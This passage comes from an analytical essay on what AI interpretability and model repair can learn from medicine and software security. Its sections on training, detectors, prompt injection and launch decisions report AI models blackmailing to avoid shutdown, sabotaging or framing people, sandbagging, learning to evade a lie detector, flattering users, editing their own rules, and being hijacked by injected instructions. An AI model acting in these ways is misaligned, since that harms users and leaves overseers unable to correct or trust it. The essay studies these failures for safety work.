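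$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}}{2}$$

which gives Qwen's own answers about 65%. On a common scale the gap is therefore about 33 points, which is still large. The probe also classified 96% of the cases correctly, compared with 70% for Qwen's answers.

### Four attempts at repair

Basu and colleagues tried four forms of steering to correct the missed cases.

The researchers tried the first method on a different model, Steerling-8B, which is designed to route its computation through 33,732 named concepts that a user can turn up or down. For each case, they adjusted the 20 concepts most closely associated with that type of danger. Oddly, turning those concepts off was the best of the main settings, but turning off random concepts worked about as well.

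The second method used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that splits a model's activity into thousands of features. In Qwen, 3,695 of these features were associated with danger. The researchers held the top 20 at the levels typical of cases Qwen had caught, but none of its verdicts changed.

Activation patching took the average difference in activity between the dangerous cases Qwen had caught and those it had missed, and added it at layer 22. The fourth method, steering with a "truthfulness separator vector", did almost the same thing at layer 23, so the two are essentially one method applied at neighbouring layers.

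| Change to the model | Model | Misses corrected | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger concepts off | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts off | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 10 | Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | Qwen | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

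The best method raised the number of dangerous cases Qwen caught from 65 (45%) to 80 (56%). At a strength of 1, it did no better than a random direction, correcting five misses and breaking five correct detections.

Even the best result may overstate how well steering works, because the researchers calculated the vector from the same 144 cases on which they tested it. They also do not report how many harmless cases the steered model flagged. If steering made Qwen more likely to flag any case, the model would catch more dangers without being any better at telling them apart from harmless cases.

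The autoencoder result is hard to interpret. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But random changes altered some of Qwen's answers in the other experiments, so a result of exactly zero could also mean a programming error stopped the change from taking effect. The autoencoder was also weak, because it learned from only about 63,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while researchers commonly use billions.

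### Did the model really contain the answer?

The probe's score may also be misleading, because a probe could do well just by recognising where a text came from. Basu wrote 132 of the 144 dangerous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real messages to Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. A classifier that called everything Basu wrote dangerous and every real message harmless would be right 80% of the time, with an AUROC of 83%.

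The probe did better than that. At 96% accuracy it made about 15 errors, so it must have been right in at least 65 of the 80 cases where the source points to the wrong answer, and it cannot have relied on the source alone. However, only 12 of the real messages were dangerous, and the probe could have missed all 12 and still scored 96%. The paper, including its appendix, does not give separate results for the two sources, so we can't tell how well the probe would find dangerous messages from real patients, which is what a clinic would want it for.

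Another reason for doubt is a result in the appendix, where a probe at the very first layer already has an AUROC of 96%, although the model has barely begun to process the text. The researchers averaged the activity over the whole message, and at that layer the average mostly records which words the message contains. Much of the probe's success may therefore come from telltale words such as "overdose", which a simple word count could pick up without an AI model. The study does not compare the probe with a word count, so "the text contains clues to the answer" fits the data about as well as "the model knows the answer".

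Qwen also did better than the headline figure suggests. The researchers counted an answer as a detection only if it contained certain phrases, such as "call your doctor". Qwen often recommended contacting "the patient's healthcare provider" instead, which was sensible because, in the prompt, a care coordinator had shared the message. With a broader list of phrases, Qwen caught 73% of the dangerous cases, so about 40 of the 79 misses were probably detections. Some of the 19 corrections may therefore be only changes of wording. Basu and colleagues reply that they used the same list before and after steering, but that makes the comparison fair only if steering did not affect the wording.

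A narrower result still holds. On one task, with two small models, steering corrected few errors, and a classifier trained on the model's activity sorted the cases better than the model's answers did. Basu and colleagues suggest using such a classifier as an independent monitor that refers doubtful cases to a person. This seems better than steering because nobody has to fix the model. But if 6% of messages are dangerous, as among the real messages, only about 60% of the alarms from a monitor with 96% sensitivity and specificity would be correct.

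Steering can work much better when researchers first trace how a fault arises. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-choice questions, all of which it answered correctly. When a sentence before the question suggested that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. The researchers found that a feature associated with refusal was drawing the model's attention away from the correct option. Turning down that feature raised accuracy to 93%.

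This is preliminary work on a very simple task, and Anthropic asks readers to treat it like a talk at a lab meeting. The repair also has a drawback, since the repaired model gives correct answers to people who have said they mean harm. Still, the work shows that Basu's results don't hold in every case. His team chose features because they were associated with danger, whereas Goel and colleagues looked for the feature that caused the wrong answers.

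### Judging interpretability by what people can do with it

Orgad and colleagues want the field to judge its work by such results. They count a decision only if people would not have made it without the insight. They grade work on how precisely it specifies an action and how well that action has been tested. By this standard, Basu's monitor is a fairly precise proposal but untested so far, while his steering experiments were well specified but mostly failed.

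They name three groups of barriers. The first is incentives. Researchers can publish a new method without showing that it is useful, and reviewers may dismiss a practical application as "merely engineering". Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who thought the work was not actionable enough.

The methods are another barrier. Many experiments use small models and artificial tasks, such as predicting a single word. Researchers also tend to compare interpretability methods only with one another. AxBench, a benchmark that Orgad and colleagues cite, found that careful prompting and ordinary fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) often steer a model better than interpretability methods do. Basu's study has this weakness too, since it tried a more cautious prompt only on Steerling and did not try fine-tuning.

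Finally, the methods are hard to deploy because they require specialist knowledge and access to a model's weights. Companies usually keep the weights of their most powerful models secret, so outsiders cannot use most of these tools on the systems that worry them most.

The main objection, which Orgad and colleagues attribute to David Bau, is that nobody can predict which discoveries will be useful, so curiosity should guide some of the research. They accept this and ask only that the field keep track of what its insights make possible. Two leading teams have gone further. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's move from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving specific safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, which now favours work likely to help with safety immediately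 or within 6 to 18 months.

So far, some of the most useful applications of interpretability have been in detection. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. The steering was meant to make the test result more accurate, and it did not repair anything in the model.

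### Training as the remedy

Training changes the weights, so it could remove a fault for good. But the improvement has to carry over from the situations developers train on to other situations, which researchers call generalisation.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) examines a fault that Anthropic had reported the year before. In fictional dilemmas, AI models sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime, and then tried several kinds of training.

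| Training material | Tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

About 10,000 examples of good behaviour in nearly identical situations barely helped. Examples that gave the reasons for the behaviour worked much better. The most efficient examples were conversations in which the AI gave a user advice, even though the user faced the dilemma rather than the AI. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice, then rewrote each piece to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

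The advice-trained model also did better than the others on a broader automated audit, which is stronger evidence than the test score. In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the training material was not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

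Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, also found that training a model on documents can change what it learns from later training. They first trained each of two models on documents about a different specification of how it should behave, then gave both identical alignment training. The models ended up with different values. This gives developers another way to influence generalisation, but it also means they cannot predict the effect of a set of training examples from the examples alone.

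Faults that researchers can already measure are becoming easy to repair. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training to fix ten known faults. These included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules). Each training run took about half an hour on one chip. The best methods significantly reduced all ten faults and largely preserved the model's general ability. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The best of the agents' methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

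These agents need a benchmark to measure whether they are succeeding. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) gives the example of privacy violations, for which three public benchmarks already exist, but there is no benchmark for a hidden goal that nobody has thought to test for.

Lindsey is less optimistic about training in general. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also saw poor generalisation, both in their first attempt and with Sonnet 4.5, but they and Lindsey disagree about how often the better methods succeed. Kutasov's team has controlled experiments to support its view, though mostly on small or older models. Lindsey's judgement is more recent and covers stronger models, but he leads a team whose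 work is more valuable if training alone is not enough.

Later events favour Lindsey's view. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic has used their techniques on every production model since Opus 4.5. Yet in 2026 the company disclosed that Claude models, including Claude Mythos 5, which came after Opus 4.5, had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The new training may have prevented other misbehaviour, but it did not carry over to those tests. Kutasov's team had written that its methods could not replace good rewards in training, and that its tests could not rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

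### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is well known to developers of AI agents, but nobody knows how to remove the flaw. An attacker hides instructions in material that a model will process, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Detecting the general flaw doesn't require interpretability.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's text as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate, but a language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text. The centre warned that prompt injection might never have a comparable fix, and advised organisations to limit the damage a successful attack could do. OpenAI wrote in the same month that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully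 solved.

Training makes these attacks less likely to succeed, but published defences have often done worse than their designers expected. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks got through, but most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time against attackers who adapted to them.

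Restricting the system around the model is more dependable. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues designed a system that plans its actions from the user's request alone, so text the model reads later cannot add new steps. It completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. This design limits the harm when the model is misled, but doesn't make the model any harder to mislead. For now, this kind of mitigation is the best anyone can offer.

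### How far can anyone trust the detectors?

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once believed that interpretability could provide highly reliable protection against deceptive AI, but by 2025 he had changed his mind. Today's tools describe a model's activity only approximately, and many concepts overlap in the same activity, so a search that finds no sign of deception may have missed it. Nanda still thinks interpretability is useful as one of several imperfect checks, since it may catch what the others miss.

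An experiment on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, supports his caution. In 2025 Jordan Taylor and colleagues had one team train some models to hide their abilities and another team try to identify which ones. Neither the models' answers nor simple probes could consistently distinguish sandbagging from real weakness. But further training on correct answers brought out the hidden abilities, so repair was ahead of detection for this fault.

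A detector can also stop working once developers train a model against it. In 2025, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave used a lie detector to help decide which answers to reward in a model's training. In some conditions, the model learned to evade the detector and lied undetected more than 85% of the time. It became honest if the detector was sensitive enough or if the researchers kept the model closer to its original behaviour, so a good detector can lead to a remedy.

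Developers also monitor models by reading the reasoning the models write before answering. This may be getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If written reasoning reveals less, probes matter more, but researchers will also have less to check them against.

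### Which gap is it?

AI models mainly have the first of the three gaps, a missing remedy. Prompt injection is the clearest case. Broader misbehaviour has partial remedies, but nobody can predict how well they will generalise.

When a fault has a good benchmark, automated researchers can try many fixes quickly, so repair capacity is not the main constraint. A company that runs its own model can update it for all its users at once, whereas a software patch has to reach each computer separately. If a model's weights are public, however, people may keep using old copies.

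Unneeded treatment is possible in AI models, but nobody has measured how common it is. Basu's team found thousands of features associated with danger, and changing the top 20 had no effect. Developers who trained against every suspicious pattern inside a model would probably spend much of their effort on patterns that never affect its behaviour, and might damage useful abilities.

Repairs are also harder to verify in AI than in software. A programmer can usually check that a patch has closed a particular hole, but an AI developer who tries to train away a fault may only have taught the model to pass the test for it. To find out, the developer needs a second test that was not used in the training. For faults such as hidden goals, researchers do not yet have even one reliable test.

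## Which lessons from medicine and software apply to AI?

The lesson that applies best to AI is to decide, before testing a model, what people would do in response to each possible result. Four others apply with more reservations: searching only where a result could change a decision, counting repairs and outcomes instead of findings, tracking the faults that nobody repairs, and sending each finding to someone who can act on it.

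### Earlier comparisons

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a "brain scan" for AI models that would very probably reveal a tendency to lie or seek power, along with many other problems. Developers would use it as doctors use an MRI scan, to diagnose a disease, prescribe a drug and see how well the drug is working. He bet that interpretability would become this reliable within five to ten years, but worried that AI might advance too quickly for it to arrive in time. He assumed a treatment would be available, but the main treatment in AI is further training, which often generalises poorly.

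*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) takes much more from medicine. Jihoon Jeong, who has a medical degree, compares today's interpretability with the anatomy that Andreas Vesalius published in 1543. Vesalius could show where the liver was, but not how to recognise hepatitis. Systematic methods of diagnosis and treatment came more than three centuries later. Jeong proposes 15 branches of model medicine, with named syndromes and a standard form for case reports. This is still mostly a plan, as he admits that the part on treatment is "entirely theoretical" and he has gone through the whole diagnostic procedure only once.

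Other researchers have borrowed from software security. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) adapts coordinated disclosure to AI models. Because the usual definition of a vulnerability leaves out faults such as bias, the paper counts as a flaw any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and limits. It also proposes an independent panel to settle disputes. A Stanford working paper, *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, applies disclosure policies to deliberate attacks on AI. For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues consulted 49 experts from AI companies, security organisations, universities and elsewhere, then built a working reporting system.

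Some comparisons with software mislead people. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says many security professionals think the two attacks are alike, and he calls this comparison dangerous. People who believe it will expect a complete fix for prompt injection, which may never exist. He writes that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. Amodei's MRI comparison could mislead people in the same way, by suggesting that a treatment exists for whatever the scan finds.

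### Decide the response before running the test

In medicine, people sometimes make part of a decision before they get any bad news. People who ask for a Huntington's test first discuss what they would do with either result, and patients under active surveillance know which changes will lead to treatment.

OpenAI had no such plan in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well in automated tests and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI allowed certain safety tests to block a launch, but it had no equivalent rule for a model's personality, and its launch process included no test for sycophancy. It therefore had to decide on the spot whether a few testers' unease outweighed the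 good results, and it released the update. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release, and later called the launch the wrong decision. It has since promised to block launches over problems like this one, even when it cannot measure them precisely and the other results are good.

Testers can also find a problem in time to fix it. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reports that an outside group, Apollo Research, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, even inside Anthropic, because it schemed and deceived so often. *Notes on Claude 4 system card* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the early version was too ready to obey harmful instructions, a fault the company had not yet mitigated when Apollo ran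 its tests. Anthropic had seen much the same problem itself, so Apollo's advice may not have changed much, but both warnings came early enough to act on.

A plan is only useful if people follow it. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* suggests commitments that take effect when a detector finds that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. These could be legal contracts that work as a bet between people who are more and less worried about the model. But Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that staff fear executives will put profit first. In 2025, Amodei doubted that companies could slow down to deal with risks, and compared it to stopping a freight train with your toe. That may have been too pessimistic. Parekh (2026), in *Frontier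 AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, writes that by late September OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July.

No plan can cover every finding. OpenAI's launch process had no rule for sycophancy because the company was not testing for it. Developers therefore also need a default response to unexpected findings, such as delaying the release until someone has investigated.

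### A model that nobody can repair

A developer who cannot repair a model can still withhold it. Suppose that withholding a sound model costs 1 unit in lost benefits, and that withholding a faulty one saves 20. (All the numbers in this example are assumptions.) The formula for the treatment threshold gives

$$\frac{1}{1+20}\approx 4.8\%$$

so the developer should withhold any model that has more than a 4.8% chance of being faulty.

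If 2% of models like this one are faulty, the developer should release it untested. Now add a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. For every 1,000 such models, it would give these results on average:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

An alarm raises the probability of a fault from 2% to 14% (16 out of 114), which is well above the threshold, so the developer should withhold the model. Withholding the 16 faulty models saves 320 units and withholding the 98 sound ones loses 98, for a net gain of 222. Detection is useful here even though there is no remedy and 86% of the alarms are false.

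The detector is worth nothing if the developer would release the model despite an alarm. This could easily happen, because much of the harm from a faulty model falls on other people. Suppose the developer bears the whole cost of withholding a model but only a tenth of the harm from releasing a faulty one. Withholding a faulty model then saves the developer only 2 units, so it would withhold a model only if the chance of a fault were above 33%. An alarm that is right 14% of the time will not change its decision. With this detector, the developer would have to bear about 31% of the harm for withholding to be in its interest. A law that made developers pay for more of the damage could therefore make the same detector far more useful.

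People may also misread the alarm. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that even doctors can mistake a test's sensitivity for its positive predictive value. A developer who makes this mistake and expects 80% of alarms to be right may stop trusting the detector after a few false ones, even though a 14% chance that an alarm is right is enough to act on.

Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and she reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking incidents. If internal use still did half the harm, withholding a faulty model would save only 10 units. The threshold for withholding would rise to 9.1%. An alarm would still justify withholding the model, but the gain from testing would fall from 222 units to 62. Some insiders go further and think companies should stop training new models altogether.

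### Do not search where no result matters

American guidelines advise against a biopsy for most thyroid nodules under 10 mm, partly because finding a tiny cancer would seldom help the patient. By the same reasoning, a company that is certain to release a model gains nothing from scanning the model's internals again, unless the result could change how it monitors the model or what it lets the model do.

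This lesson is weaker for AI, because an unneeded test on a model wastes time and computing power but does not injure anybody. A test result can also affect more decisions. For example, the monitor that Basu and colleagues proposed would send doubtful medical cases to a person. Redwood Research adds that staff who believe a warning could supervise the model differently, and that researchers could use a good detector to learn which kinds of training prevent a fault.

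People disagree about whether evidence from inside a model could persuade a company or a government to do something expensive. Amodei thinks interpretability is the most likely source of a "smoking gun", evidence of danger strong enough to make a slowdown just possible. Redwood Research doubts this, because it expects most decision-makers to ignore a suspicious probe reading, however good the theory behind it, if nobody can point to anything the model did wrong. So it recommends using internal evidence to find an input on which the model visibly misbehaves. Researchers should not search too hard, though, because with enough effort they might make any model look bad.

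Events in 2026 fit Redwood's view better. OpenAI's second pause came amid many reports of AI agents doing things nobody had asked for, which people can understand without knowing what a probe is. A team that builds a detector should therefore ask who would act on its alarm and what else that person would need to see.

### Count repairs and outcomes

Survival among Taiwanese women with lung cancer more than doubled, but the rate at which women there died of the disease stayed about the same. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) applies this lesson to AI that helps doctors. A program that finds as many polyps as possible during a colonoscopy is not necessarily best for the patient, because some findings lead only to more treatment and its risks.

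Figures about AI models are easy to misread in the same way. Amodei writes that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but we can't tell from that number whether any of them helped to repair a fault. The total reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) is just as hard to interpret. Like South Korea's thyroid cancer rate, it could rise because the problem is growing or because people are looking harder. It would be more useful to know how many incidents led to a change in a model or its permissions, and whether the same behaviour came back.

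Outcomes are harder to count in AI than in medicine. The European prostate trial followed men for 23 years, but a company may replace a model within months. Developers also can't wait for a catastrophe to learn whether a repair worked. They have to rely on test scores, which may improve without any change in the outcome that matters, as CD4 counts did in the Concorde trial.

But AI developers also have a large advantage, as Jeong points out, because they can treat one copy of a model, leave an identical copy untreated and compare the two. Jeong made a similar comparison of three models before and after instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests). All three tuned models answered a factual question correctly, so an ordinary test would have missed any difference between them. But when he disturbed their internal activity, he found that tuning had made one model more fragile and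 another sturdier, and had not changed the third. Comparing copies avoids the differences between patients that complicate medical trials, but the results of a test may still not hold in real use.

### Follow the faults that nobody repairs

Doctors at Kuma Hospital left thousands of thyroid tumours in place and kept checking them, and so learned which ones grow. An AI developer could likewise keep a list of known faults it has decided not to repair and record which ones later cause trouble.

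Jeong's classification covers such faults. The lowest of its three levels is for faults that have appeared only in artificial tests. A fault moves up a level if it also appears in limited real use, and Jeong treats it as a confirmed disorder only if it does harm in unrestricted use. He introduced this rule after mistakenly diagnosing a disorder in agents built on the small model Mistral 7B. In a simulation, the agents had survived between 15% and 95% of the time, depending on their instructions and surroundings. He later withdrew the diagnosis because it rested only on a stress test.

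Unlike a tumour, a fault in a model does not grow, because the weights stay the same until somebody retrains the model. But the fault may do more harm over time as people connect the model to email or other agents, or as attackers learn to exploit it. An agent can also change while its weights stay the same. Jeong describes one that kept its rules of behaviour in a file it could edit. The file changed 14 times in 30 days, and the agent made 12 of those changes itself, including one that deleted the phrase "eager to please" from its own description. Anyone monitoring this agent would have to check the file as well as the model.

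Outsiders can rarely do this kind of follow-up. Cattell and colleagues note that most companies offer their models only as an online service. Users often cannot tell which version they are using, and once the company has fixed a fault, outsiders can no longer reproduce it. Researchers would need companies to keep old versions available.

Consent is a more serious obstacle. Kuma's patients chose to accept the risk of waiting, but a developer who leaves a fault in place makes that choice for other people, as Herbert Green did for many of the women in his Auckland study. Leaving a fault in place seems acceptable only if the likely harm is small and reversible and the developer tells users about the fault. Developers would have to study a dangerous fault in a closed test environment, though the Claude break-ins showed that even this is not entirely safe.

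### Send findings to someone who can act

Facebook's developers fixed most of the problems Infer found once its warnings reached them while they were still working on the code. In AI, a report may never reach the right person. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that many researchers did not know which one to use or were unaware that some existed. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Developers need to know the model's version and how and where the person was using it, but most systems asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box. When a flaw affects many companies' models, the finder currently has to report it to each company separately.

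FLARE-AI can send a single report to several developers and coordinating bodies, including CERT/CC, an American centre that already coordinates software disclosures. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* explains that CERT/CC experts will review the reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure to the affected companies. This should save finders a lot of work. But if reporting becomes easier and nobody removes the weak reports first, developers could end up with a queue like curl's.

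Attaching a fix to a flaw report is harder in AI than in software. Cattell and colleagues point out that software flaws have clear remedies, whereas an AI developer may have to retrain a model, redesign it or change what it is for. An outsider without the weights can do none of this. Deciding what counts as a flaw also takes more work, because everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. For example, a report that a spam filter missed one email is almost useless, but one that shows an easy way past the filter is valuable.

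The best substitute for a patch is probably a reliable way to reproduce the fault and a mitigation the developer can apply at once. OpenAI mitigated sycophancy in GPT-4o this way. On the Sunday night before it began the full withdrawal, it changed the standing instructions the model received with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm.

### How AI differs from the precedents

AI developers have options that doctors lack. They can withhold a model, retrain it or go back to an earlier version. OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours. Going back works only if the earlier version does not have the fault, and it does not fix copies that other people have downloaded.

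HIV blood screening is a closer precedent for AI than Huntington's testing, because a faulty model often harms people who had no say in its release. People at risk of Huntington's can reasonably refuse the test because the result mainly concerns them. Blood banks have no similar right to avoid learning whether their blood is infected, and neither do AI developers when it comes to faults in their models. Blood banks could also act on test results without a cure, by discarding suspect donations and accepting many false positives. But they can replace a discarded donation cheaply, whereas withholding a powerful model may cost a company a lot and leave a competitor free to release a similar one.

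Doctors learned roughly how common many diseases were from autopsies, registries and trials. Nobody has comparable figures for serious faults in AI models. In the withholding example, the detector is useful only if between about 0.6% and 18% of models are faulty, because outside that range no result would change the decision. Two experts who agree about the detector and the stakes could therefore still disagree about whether the test is worth running, because they have different estimates of how common faults are.

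Every copy of a model has the same faults, so a fault that a detector misses in a popular model reaches all its users at once. A scan that misses a tumour harms one patient, and the errors in a large screening programme average out, but a company that releases only a few models a year cannot rely on such averages. A single repair can also reach every user, so it makes sense to spend far more on diagnosing one model than on diagnosing one patient.

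Training a model against a detector may stop the detector from flagging a fault without removing the fault, so Amodei wants developers to keep interpretability as an independent check and be very hesitant to train on its results.

### Does the choice of precedents bias the lessons?

A sceptic could object that Huntington's disease and unpatched software are selective comparisons for AI, because the gap between diagnosis and treatment lasted in both, and people tend to forget problems that were solved quickly. The objection is right about forecasting, so we cannot use these cases to predict how long AI developers will wait for better remedies.

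Yet some of the gaps closed. Effective treatment for HIV came 11 years after the antibody test. David C writes that SQL injection first appeared in the 1990s, that attacks peaked around 2010 and that it is now rare in websites. Programmers adopted safer methods and defaults only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. Until then, website owners had to decide how to manage the flaw. The five lessons concern decisions of that kind, which people face however long a gap lasts.

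The choice of cases may still make detection look less valuable than it is. An early finding is more useful if a remedy is coming soon, as one was for people who tested positive for HIV in 1995. Automated researchers have already reduced ten well-measured faults in AI models, so the gap between diagnosis and treatment may be short for some faults. Those faults are probably worth looking for earlier than the medical cases suggest. There is no comparable sign that a remedy for hidden goals is coming.
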